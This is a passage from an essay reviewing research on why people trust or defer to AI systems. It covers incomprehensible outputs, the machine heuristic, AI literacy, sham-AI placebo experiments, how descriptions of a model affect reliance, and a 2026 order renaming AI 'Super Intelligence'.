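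The numbers were Q-values, which are a program's estimates of how much future reward each move will bring. If the value is 1.2 for left and 3.4 for right, the program goes right. Someone who knew this could predict the robot's next move, but still couldn't tell from the numbers why right was better.

Some of the 83 participants who had no background in AI or programming wrote comments that match step 3 almost exactly. One could not understand the numbers and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent". Others mentioned the robot's "mystery and aura of higher intelligence" and its "cryptic incomprehensibility". Ehsan and Riedl (2021) discuss the same study in *Explainability Pitfalls* and warn that a dishonest designer could use made-up numbers to induce over-trust.

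The participants also ranked the robots on five questions, and the rankings are less dramatic than the comments. The table shows which robot each group preferred, the one with the numbers or the one that only announced its moves. The other group was 96 students in a university AI course.

| Question | No AI background | AI students |
|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to understand? | Announcing robot | Announcing robot |
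| Which seems more intelligent? | No clear preference | Number robot |
| Which inspires more confidence that it can do the task? | Announcing robot | No clear preference |
| Which deserves a second chance after failing? | Announcing robot | No clear preference |
| Which is friendlier? | Announcing robot | Announcing robot |

People without AI training did not rank the number robot as more intelligent than the others, and they had less confidence in it. Its incomprehensible numbers may have kept its intelligence ranking from being lower, since it ranked below the announcing robot on every other question. But the confidence rankings suggest that many of these people would have avoided the number robot if they had been choosing which robot to send for the food.

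The AI students were the ones who found the number robot harder to understand yet more intelligent. Many of them could not interpret the numbers either, but they took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm, and some thought they could use them to repair the robot. The same algorithm controlled all three robots. A little training did not stop the students from being impressed by the numbers, and may have given them a new reason to be.

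The students also ranked the robot that gave reasons as more intelligent than the number robot, so a system evidently doesn't have to confuse people to seem intelligent.

### A rule of thumb about machines

People may also think highly of a system just because it is a machine. Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, calls this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. Its favourable form is the assumption that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people. Some people instead assume that machines cannot handle anything subtle.

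In Sundar and Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people made airline reservations and were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Sundar said in Penn State's account of the study that the type of agent made no difference to people who did not believe in the machine heuristic. But the experiment was about privacy, and people can trust a machine with a card number without thinking it is clever.

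People also tend to prefer machines when they take advice. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people usually followed advice from an algorithm more than identical advice from humans, although this depended on whether and how the researchers showed the adviser's performance. The University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* (2021) reports that people rely more on algorithms as tasks get harder. Harder tasks lower people's confidence in themselves, so they might rely more on the algorithm even if their opinion of it hasn't improved.

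People can use this heuristic without being confused. The shopkeeper trusts his calculator because calculators have always been right, and he would trust it just as much if he had built it himself. The heuristic is therefore mostly an alternative to step 3, like the Air Force researchers' proposal that people fall back on their general beliefs about machines.

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, used three surveys of 1,129 people in total to develop a questionnaire for measuring the heuristic. They identified six sets of descriptions that indicate it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Some people may think machines are superior partly because they are complex. But "rigid" and "superfluous" are on the list too, and surveys like these cannot show whether complexity makes anyone think better of a machine.

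The heuristic may also no longer be specific to machines. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet that seemed to come from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the heuristic rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased. Ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI sources, except among people who scored high on the heuristic, and that result came from an unplanned analysis. If the heuristic were simply a belief that machines are better than people, it should not go with a high opinion of journalists, so the questionnaire may partly measure a general readiness to believe things.

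Even people who firmly believe that machines are superior do not always defer to them. In three experiments reported in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet and colleagues had nearly 275 students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated or a human aid. The students said they favoured the automated aid, but during the task they were more likely to disregard a useful automated aid than a useful human one. The researchers suggested that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so its mistakes stand out and count heavily against it. The idea of a perfect automation schema comes from their work. The aids they tested were far simpler than current AI.

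### Magic without a high opinion of AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. In the researchers' online survey of 301 people, 64% predicted that those who knew more would be keener, and all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

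AI literacy here means what a person actually knows about AI. Six of the studies measured it with a multiple-choice test of 25 or 17 questions. Receptivity means willingness to use AI or to have it used. The last column of the table shows how receptivity changed with each additional correct answer on the test.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
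| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Favourable views of AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
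| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel, in two groups | Prefer AI to a human for ten tasks that seem to need human qualities (1 to 7) | −0.12 |
| 7 | | The same, for ten tasks that do not | +0.08 |

Study 1 compared 27 countries using an index of AI talent, which counted things like AI job titles and coursework, and a late 2021 survey of attitudes to AI. If one country had twice the talent score of another, its agreement with favourable statements about AI was about 6 percentage points lower. The gap shrank to under 4 points after adjusting for differences in income, education and life expectancy.

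The relationship was quite strong in some studies and weak in others. In study 4, someone who scored one standard deviation below average on the test leaned towards AI about 0.9 points more than someone who scored one standard deviation above. In study 5, the difference was only about 0.2 points.

Tully and colleagues explain the pattern with an analogy to conjuring. Suppose a program predicts which jokes people will find funny. People who know that it looks for patterns in past ratings realise that it can do this without a sense of humour, but others may feel that it has one, and that this is a kind of magic. In study 4, people who scored lower on knowledge of AI agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and were also keener on AI. Study 5 found the same for feelings of awe, such as goosebumps at the thought of AI. But in study 4, seeing AI as magical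 accounted for only between a tenth and a third of the link between knowledge and receptivity.

Some results from study 5 seem to count against step 3, which the findings so far seem to support. The study also asked people how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. People with lower literacy scores rated it as less capable and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. When the researchers took both opinions into account, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger. In follow-ups to study 6, people who knew less again did not think AI was more capable, and they considered it less ethical.

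Here, people who understood AI less had a lower opinion of its ability but wanted it anyway. This differs from the simple version of step 3, in which people who don't understand AI defer to it because they overestimate its ability. People can feel awe at a system without respecting its competence, because awe is a feeling about how surprising something is. Someone amazed by a magician's card trick may not trust him with other work.

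A subtler version of step 3 could still be true, because Tully and colleagues did not ask people to compare AI with themselves. Someone who rates AI 5 out of 7 at composing songs and would rate herself 1 has more reason to defer to it than a musician who rates AI 6 and herself 7, even though the musician has a higher opinion of AI.

Study 7 raises a different problem for the claim. The researchers used pairs of tasks from the same field, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet and checking facts for one. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, while people who knew more were keener on it for the other tasks. Comparing two photographs of a face or measuring a shadow on a scan seems closer to checking facts than to writing an opinion piece. If so, the police officers and doctors who know least about AI may not be the most eager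 to use it for those jobs.

The studies are also limited as evidence about cause because Tully and colleagues measured literacy without trying to change it. People with low scores may have been keener on AI for some other reason. In study 3, the link remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender, attitudes to technology and desire for autonomy, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations.

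Careless answering could also explain some of the results. A person who clicks at random does badly on a test and scores near the middle of every rating scale. If attentive people mostly deny that AI is magical and mostly want a human to write their opinion pieces, random clickers will seem unusually awed by AI and keen to use it. Carelessness probably doesn't explain everything, because the researchers used attention checks, and adjusting for general knowledge in study 3 should have removed some of the problem. However, 42% of the students in study 2 failed the attention check, though excluding them did not change the significance of the result.

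The seven studies do not show whether people who want to use AI also accept its mistakes, because none of them gave participants a wrong AI answer to accept or reject. They also used surveys and tools from before 2025, when AI was much less capable, and the balance between how magical and how capable AI seems may have shifted since.

### Losing confidence when an AI disagrees

If people think a machine is smarter than they are, its disagreement should make them doubt themselves. Soleimanof and Neufeld published a study of conflicting AI advice in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes its design. The 440 participants each had a short conversation with another player, and each player decided how much money to give the other. Participants then predicted how much they had received, rated their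 confidence, and saw an estimate supposedly made by an AI system, after which they could revise their prediction. No AI had analysed the conversation, and the researchers had set the estimate above or below each participant's prediction.

Participants were less confident after seeing the advice than before, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. These people did not rely on the supposed AI, but it still seems to have affected what they believed about themselves. An experiment that counted only how often people changed their answers would have missed their drop in confidence.

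The study is weaker evidence than it first appears because it compared the same people before and after advice, with no control group that received none. Some of the fall in confidence might have happened without advice if people had thought about their prediction for longer and rated their confidence again. The comparison between people who accepted the advice and people who rejected it is also flawed, because people chose which group to be in. Those who keep their own answer still disagree with the advice, while those who move closer to it have partly resolved the disagreement.

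People can lose confidence in their own answer when an AI disagrees without believing that the AI is superior. Someone whose friend remembers a restaurant's closing time differently can reasonably become less sure of it, even if the friend's memory is no better than their own.

The study also found that, among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. These participants seem to have weighed the advice against their own judgement instead of deferring to it automatically. Confidence made less difference among participants whose confidence and accuracy were poorly matched.

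In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to AI instead sharply increased confidence. But many of those participants had no answer of their own, and the chatbot supplied one. In the money-sharing game, everyone had already committed to a prediction when the advice contradicted it. An AI answer can therefore make people more or less sure of themselves, depending on what they thought beforehand.

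### When not understanding puts people off

A good deal of research suggests that people often trust a system less because they don't understand it. *Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans et al., 2019) compared humans with a computer program at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The program did better than strangers, friends and family members, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought the way humans recommend jokes was easier to understand.

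Medical AI has met with the same reluctance. In *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge asked people about decisions made by doctors and by algorithms, such as whether a mark on the skin was cancerous. People felt they understood the doctor better, but this was largely an illusion. Most had no real idea how a dermatologist recognises a melanoma, and hadn't noticed this until they were asked to explain it. After trying to explain how the decision was made, they lowered their ratings of their own understanding more for the doctor than for the algorithm.

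People were more reluctant to use an algorithm than a doctor, but brief descriptions that made the algorithm feel easier to understand increased their willingness to use it. The researchers found a similar effect with online advertisements for a skin cancer app, in a sample of about 14,000 people.

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the double standard. People have some sense of how they would make a decision themselves, and they project this onto another person more readily than onto an algorithm. A patient imagines herself looking at the mole, noticing its uneven edge and becoming worried, and she assumes that the doctor does something similar. She cannot imagine a neural network's reasoning this way, so the doctor's feels more familiar, even though she cannot observe either.

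These results appear to contradict the AI literacy studies by Tully and colleagues, though Longoni worked on both sets of research. One difference is that AI literacy is general knowledge, while the skin cancer experiments dealt with a feeling of understanding one particular decision. A person can fail a test about AI and still feel that she understands a skin cancer app after reading two sentences about it. The researchers in the medical AI experiments also changed how well people felt they understood the algorithm, so the evidence that opacity causes people to be less willing to use AI is better than the evidence that it causes them to be more willing.

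However, most of these experiments study the choice between an algorithm and a human, which is only part of the problem. A radiologist whose hospital has already installed a program, or an officer who has received a match from a colleague, is no longer making that choice. A person could be reluctant to adopt a black box and still accept its wrong answers once they appear on the screen.

### What decides between awe and aversion

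Someone watches a chess player make a move she cannot understand. The player might be a master, someone about as good as she is, or someone who moves pieces at random. Suppose a master's moves puzzle her 60% of the time, an equal's 20% and a random player's 90%.

Suppose a chess player sees a move that puzzles her. If a famous chess program made it, she might have started out 70% sure that the program plays like a master, 25% sure that it is about her equal and 5% sure that it moves at random. After the move, these probabilities should be about 82%, 10% and 9%. If a stranger in a park made the same move, she might have started with 10%, 60% and 30%, and should end with about 13%, 27% and 60%. In both cases, the move is mainly evidence that the player isn't her equal. She concludes that the program is probably brilliant and that the stranger probably can't play.

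Reputation could therefore explain why the same opacity impresses people in one setting and puts them off in another. It also fits Sperber's account, in which readers admire an obscure guru because they already believed in him. Results have a similar effect. If the stranger wins the game, observers will struggle to believe that he was moving at random, and his strange moves will start to look deep. An observer who expected perfection from the famous program may decide that it was never any good if it loses its queen for nothing.

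Whether people follow a system's advice also depends on their opinion of their own ability. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 529 people played a decision-making game with advice from a computer assistant. Those who said they were more familiar with the kind of task reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less, apparently because they thought they were better than it. Since this effect depended on self-reported familiarity, it does not protect a modest expert from deferring too much, and it may lead an overconfident novice to reject good advice.

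The effect of knowing about AI may depend on how much a person knows. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they know.

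A curve like this would also help explain why studies that look for a straight-line relationship between knowledge of AI and enthusiasm for it can disagree, since their results would depend on how many complete beginners took part. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so they did not show that learning about AI moves anyone along the curve. If it does, a short introductory course could make people who were wary of AI more likely to accept its mistakes.

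## What happens when people are told that a system is smart

Most people hear or read something about an AI system before they use it, whether from an advertisement, a colleague or the first line on the screen. Step 4 of the claim is that they defer more if this makes the system sound smart. In Spichak's *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (2024), Nyalleng Moorosi, a senior researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, blames marketing that makes AI sound "so advanced, and so capable, that people are afraid to question it". Moorosi says people whose own judgement conflicts with the system's then "really doubt themselves".

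If Moorosi is right, praise for a system should raise people's expectations of it, make them accept more of its wrong answers, and lower their opinion of their own judgement. To test all three effects, researchers would have to give everyone the same outputs, including some wrong ones, vary only the description of the system, and ask people about their own judgement as well as about the system. Experiments on framing have mostly measured expectations.

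### Four kinds of description

Suppose an app identifies birds from recordings of their song. Its maker could advertise that it uses AI, that it is intelligent, that it identifies the right bird 92% of the time, or that it beats expert birdwatchers.

A buyer can learn roughly how the app works from the label "AI", but hardly anything about how good it is. "Intelligent" is praise too vague for any buyer to prove false. The 92% figure is more useful because a buyer can compare it with other apps' figures and, with some patience, test it. It may still mislead if the maker tested the app on clean recordings and the buyer lives beside a noisy motorway.

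Only the boast about expert birdwatchers compares the app with people, so it should matter most to step 3, in which people come to think a system is superior to them. A buyer who believes it will probably conclude that the app is better than she is too, since she isn't an expert.

Advertisements usually mix these descriptions, and chatbots also make claims about themselves. Experiments often mix the descriptions too, so it is hard to tell which part had an effect.

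### A gauge that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, tested whether people would believe in a system that had no ability. They built a web page with a text box and a gauge, which they called the E-meter. They asked participants to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally, and told them that an intelligent algorithm was interpreting their feelings as they wrote.

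The gauge moved as people typed, but the meaning of the words made no difference. Each word of more than four letters pushed it up or down at random, with a slight bias towards positive or negative over the whole text. It didn't react to short words such as "the", so the algorithm seemed to be skipping words that carry no feeling.

Twelve people tried the program and gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate. This is odd because people should know their own mood better than any program does.

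Many of them tested the gauge and were impressed. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and reasoned that family and trust are good things. This person later found the gauge wrong, but still described how it had met expectations. Another added cheerful words to a gloomy paragraph, saw little reaction, and found that "somewhat impressive".

Others made excuses for it. "I did not give it enough to work with," wrote one. Three participants wrote as if the gauge could detect how they really felt, beyond what they had written. One of them, for example, thought the text alone deserved a neutral or slightly negative reading, but that the gauge's very negative reading fit the hard week they'd had.

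Chance also made the participants look more gullible than they were. If the gauge is equally likely to rise or fall on any word, it will rise on both "father" and "trust" one time in four. Its overall drift will also match the writer's mood about half the time, so perhaps six of the twelve saw the gauge end on the correct side. Typing the same word repeatedly would have been a better test, because the gauge would move the same way four times in a row only one time in eight.

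Springer and colleagues say that twelve people are far too few to estimate how common such reactions are. Four came from the researchers' own circle and tried early versions, which the researchers changed after each person. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit.

A bigger problem for step 4 is that everyone heard the same description. Springer and colleagues think people overlooked the gauge's errors because it sounded like AI, but they had no comparison group that was told it was, say, a simple word counter. People might have overlooked the same errors in a word counter, since many readers find their horoscope accurate without being told that it is intelligent.

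### Help from an AI that did not exist

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, which may still make patients feel better because they expect it to. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to software. It compared people who expected no help with people who had been promised help from an AI system that did not exist.

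For the first of two experiments, the researchers recruited 369 people online and kept 255 after removing those who had misunderstood the instructions or barely attempted the task. Participants had to unscramble 20 words. One group was told that the difficulty would not be adjusted. A second was told that puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. The third was told that a neural network would use their webcam to estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose puzzles to suit. In fact, everybody got the same 20 words in random order.

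Only the second group, whose system counted mistakes, expected to do significantly better than the group without help, and only that group still thought so afterwards. It also rated its assistant as more useful than the third group did (14.8 against 12.2, on a scale from 4 to 28). If sophistication and mystery impress people, the third group should have had the highest expectations, because its webcam system sounds cleverer and its workings were a mystery. The two groups' expectations did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a simple system, but it also found no advantage for the more mysterious one.

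The second group could have noticed the deception. The words had three to eight letters, so a long word must often have followed a mistake, when the rule promised an easier one. Even so, this group agreed more than the group without help that the puzzles had adapted well. People may have remembered the easy puzzles that followed mistakes and overlooked the hard ones. As in the flight simulators, people who could easily have checked a system seem not to have done so.

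In the second experiment, each person did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. This time the webcam AI raised expectations, and people still had a higher opinion of it after using it. Testing each person in both conditions makes small differences easier to detect, but it may also help participants guess what the researchers hope to find.

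Belief in the AI did not improve average scores in either experiment. In the second, people who expected a bigger benefit from the AI did relatively better with it, but this is only a correlation. Since the average benefit was about zero, people who expected little must have tended to do slightly worse with the AI than without it.

### When the description is discouraging

If praise raises expectations, criticism should lower them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* with 66 people, two of whom they later excluded. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. They did this 200 times with a supposed AI system switched on and 200 times with it off. They wore electrodes, and the researchers told them the system was using their stress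 and performance to adjust the pace.

Half the participants read that the system was cutting-edge and reliable, and had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups still expected to do better with the system on. Afterwards, the group that read the criticism agreed less strongly that the system had made the task easier (3.4 against 4.2 out of 7), but most other ratings hardly differed.

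The table compares what people expected with how they did. The expectations for the letter task average estimates from before and after it.

| Share of answers right | Expected with "AI" | Expected without | Actual with "AI" | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, second experiment (75 people) | 61% | 53% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Letters (64 people, 58 for actual scores) | 71% | 65% | 90.1% | 89.4% |

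In the word puzzles, people predicted their performance with AI almost perfectly but wrongly expected to do worse without it, so they credited a non-existent system with their own ability. In the letter task, they underestimated themselves in both conditions, probably because the letter vanished so quickly that they felt they were guessing.

People in the letter task also responded about 7 milliseconds faster with the AI on and made slightly fewer mistakes. Kloft and colleagues' statistical model suggests that they were taking in information faster. High expectations of a system can therefore improve performance slightly, perhaps because people concentrate harder when they think they have help.

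The experiment can't show whether the label "AI" matters more than any praise or criticism that comes with it, although the results are consistent with that, because every participant heard the label. No one was told about the same electrodes and adjustments under a plainer name, such as "pacing software". People may assume that any gadget works better switched on than off, or that researchers wouldn't test a harmful one. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

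Some may also have skimmed the warning. Kloft and colleagues therefore ran an online study with 95 people and analysed data from 90 of them. All of them read the negative description and answered questions about it. One group could continue whatever they answered, but the other had to get every answer right first.

| Average expectation after reading that the AI makes people perform worse | Any answers accepted (44 people) | Right answers required (46 people) |
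|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI (1 to 7, neutral 4) | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Speed with AI (0 to 100, neutral 50) | 70 | 61 |
| Extra right answers with AI | 20 | 3 |

Making people take in the warning removed most of the extra right answers they expected from the AI, though they remained mildly optimistic on the other two measures. A caution under a chatbot's text box can't lower users' expectations if they don't read it, and it may not lower them enough even if they understand it.

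Negative descriptions have more effect in some other settings. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Halbhuber and colleagues in which video game players who expected a slow connection played worse and enjoyed the game less. Most players know from experience what a slow connection does, while fewer people have noticed an AI system making them worse at something.

### The same feedback from a "basic" or an "advanced" model

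High expectations do not necessarily lead to reliance, and the sham AI in these experiments gave no advice to accept or reject. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave people something closer to advice. They held practice job interviews with 42 students from computer science courses. Some days later, the students read transcripts of six of their own answers and rated each from 0 to 100 for how concise it was and how anxious they sounded.

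The students then read about an AI model that had supposedly analysed their interviews. Half read that it was a "basic" model, a decision tree that a graduate student had built from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that it was an "advanced" model, a deep neural network from Meta trained on 63 million news articles and more than 100 interview transcripts. All of them had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing. The students then saw the model's ratings of 12 answers, including the original six, and rated the answers again themselves.

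Trained researchers, not a model, had rated the interviews by hand, in the same way for both groups. The students who had read about the advanced model still gave ratings closer to the system's, and moved their ratings further towards the system's on answers they had already rated. They also agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the system.

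Chu and colleagues compared the groups on six measures, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. One common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.008 here. The closeness of the ratings (p = 0.007) and the movement towards the system (p = 0.004) meet this stricter threshold, but agreement with the written advice (p = 0.031) and willingness to apply it (p = 0.044) do not. So the evidence is strongest for a change in what people did with the ratings. With only 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in trust.

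The students' behaviour may have been quite sensible. Suppose a student rates one of her answers 60 for conciseness and the system rates it 80. If her typical error is *e* and the system's is *d*, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate compromise gives the system a weight of

*e*² / (*e*² + *d*²).

If she thinks they are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5 and she should settle on 70. If she concludes from the word "advanced" that the system's typical error is half of hers, the weight is 0.8 and she should settle on 76. She has moved six points further because of the description. She reasoned correctly from what the researchers told her, but what they told her was false.

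The experiment therefore shows that a description can increase reliance, but not that it increases over-reliance. The researchers did not deliberately include any wrong ratings, so students who moved towards the system may have ended up rating themselves more accurately. There was also no group without a description, so it may be that the word "basic" and the lone graduate student put people off, while "advanced" had no effect. Since the two descriptions differed in the developer, the method and the data, the name Meta might have had more influence than the neural network.

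Expectations can affect other behaviour too. According to Kloft and colleagues, Villa and colleagues found that people with high expectations of a sham AI system took more risks. Extra risk-taking might be more dangerous than agreeing with a rating, especially when driving.

### A stated accuracy

An accuracy figure gives people a better basis for deciding when to defer than the word "advanced" does. The doctor who is right about 70% of moles can work out how likely a program is to be right when it disagrees with her. If its accuracy is *s*, hers is *u*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance is

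*s*(1 − *u*) / [*s*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *s*)].

| Program's stated accuracy | Chance that it is right when it disagrees with her |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 89% |

If she has no other information, she should side with the program when its accuracy is above 70% and with herself when it is below. An increase from 60% to 80% should therefore change whose answer she picks when they disagree, while an increase from 90% to 95% should only make her more comfortable with her decisions. A program that is right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin flip, so she should ignore it.

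*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Lai and colleagues in which people did best when they saw an AI's prediction together with a statement of its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. Spillner and colleagues take this as a sign that any information about accuracy increases trust, perhaps because a number makes a system look tested.

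The people in that experiment had poor grounds for trusting the AI, but following it happened to help them because it performed better alone than they did with or without it. The same reaction would have hurt their performance if the AI really had been right half the time.

The students in Skitka's written scenarios made better use of stated reliability, perhaps because they had two figures to compare. A single percentage, such as the 93% in Robert Dillon's case, is harder to interpret.

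### Praise that backfires

High expectations can also lower people's opinion of a system. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues, who showed people good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before they played it. Players who had seen good ratings rated the game more highly if it lived up to them, but judged it more harshly if it was poor. Overselling an AI could likewise leave users trusting it less than they would have without the advertising.

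This can protect against over-trust only if users notice that they have been let down. A player knows within minutes that a game is boring, but a doctor who accepts a wrong "benign" may not find out for years, so she keeps her high opinion of the program. Users are therefore most likely to see through exaggerated praise where checking is easy, and the praise is most likely to do lasting harm where checking is hard. Even when checking is easy, users may not change their minds. The E-meter's users knew their own moods and still made excuses for it.

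The label "AI" can also put people off from the start. Kloft and colleagues cite work by Ragot and colleagues, in which people rated art less favourably when it was labelled as AI-made rather than human-made. Many people value a painting partly for the human effort behind it, a standard they don't apply to a spell-checker. In Jung and colleagues' experiment with short tweets, a human journalist and an AI news bot got similar ratings overall. So the label's effect varies, and people who distrust AI art may still trust an AI to do arithmetic.

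### "Super Intelligence"

The US government now uses a much grander name for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts.

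*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order justifies the new name by saying that today's systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people. But the order applies the name to everything that federal law already counts as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans.

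The name may suit a model that solves problems experts can't, but this definition also covers a spam filter and, presumably, a facial recognition program at a federal agency. Of the four kinds of description, the new name is closest to the boast about expert birdwatchers, and agencies are supposed to use the name whether or not the boast is true of the system.

If Moorosi is right about marketing, federal employees and the public should become more reluctant to question such systems. Trump seems to hope that the rebrand will at least earn the technology more respect. *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake". Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, expects the opposite effect and told AFP that if "artificial" already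 frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome". Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times.

Public opinion gives Dubé some support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the survey measured opinions of a technology and did not test what happens when a familiar program gets a new name. Alarm doesn't rule out deference either. In the studies by Tully and colleagues, people with low AI literacy were more afraid of AI and also keener to use it.

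eNCA mentions only one test of the name, a poll on Trump's own social network in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence". Schwartz (2026), in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, adds that Trump had also suggested "supreme". Such a poll shows which name his followers like, but neither eNCA nor Giella cites an experiment on whether the name changes what people do with a system's answers.

Such an experiment would be simple, but it could require many participants. Researchers could show two groups the same answers about, for example, eligibility for a benefit, under the heading "AI" for one group and "Super Intelligence" for the other. Some answers would be wrong, and the researchers would count how many of those each group accepted. If 40% of people accept a wrong answer from "AI" and 45% accept it from "Super Intelligence", the researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to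 have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person sees one wrong answer.

The existing experiments give mixed evidence. The students in Chu's experiment relied more on a model that sounded sophisticated, which suggests that the new name could have an effect. The participants in Kloft's expected an AI to help them whatever they read about it, which suggests that a grander name may do little to raise expectations. Chu's students also learned something that set their model apart from lesser ones, but if a government calls every program it uses "super", the word no longer distinguishes any of them, and people may soon stop noticing it.

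People may not see the term "Super Intelligence" consistently enough to get used to it. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### Do people think less of themselves?

There is fairly good evidence that people expect to do better when they believe an AI is helping them, but less evidence that praising the AI adds much to that expectation. Chu's experiment offers suggestive evidence about reliance, but it was small. Moorosi's point about self-doubt is the hardest to assess because researchers have seldom measured it.

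Springer and colleagues describe a study by Warshaw and colleagues that comes close. A program called KnowMe wrote a short description of each participant's personality from their social media posts. Participants were slow to correct the description even when they disagreed with it. "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am," one of them said. But the researchers had told them only that the program analysed their choice of words and compared it with personality surveys. If participants doubted themselves, it was not because anyone had told them the program was brilliant.

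In the word-puzzle experiments, people predicted that they would solve about three fewer puzzles without AI than they actually did. That would support Moorosi if people who had never heard of the AI made higher predictions, but every participant knew about it. In the first experiment, even the group without help had read about both systems, and the researchers asked its members whether they would do better than the other groups. They may have expected to do worse because they felt the others had an unfair advantage, rather than because they felt less intelligent than a machine.

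The students who moved their ratings towards the "advanced" model could likewise have done so either because they thought more of the model or because they thought less of themselves. Soleimanof and Neufeld asked about confidence in their money-sharing game and found that it fell after people saw the supposed AI's estimate, but they did not compare a flattering description of the AI with a modest one.

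Researchers could largely separate these possibilities by asking people how many of the next 20 answers the system will get right and how many they would get right alone. Suppose someone would say 14 to both before hearing the system praised. If praise changes her answers to 18 and 14, she thinks more of the system. If it changes them to 14 and 10, she thinks less of herself. The gap is four in both cases, so she might defer equally often. But telling her the system's true error rate would correct only the first mistake. To correct the second, someone would have to show her how well she does alone.

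## How an explanation can increase over-trust

In several experiments, people who got explanations accepted more of a system's outputs, including the wrong ones. These results conflict with the remedy in step 5 of the claim, which assumes that people accept wrong outputs because they can't understand a system, so explanations they can understand should make them more careful.

Suppose a garage's diagnostic program indicates that a driver's car needs a new alternator, the part that charges the battery. The repair costs £400 and the driver has doubts, so the mechanic prints the program's explanation.

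Simply being given an explanation may reassure a garage's customer. If his repair sheet reads "We recommend this repair because our system has analysed your car's data", he has learned nothing, but he may feel that a garage willing to give reasons is probably honest.

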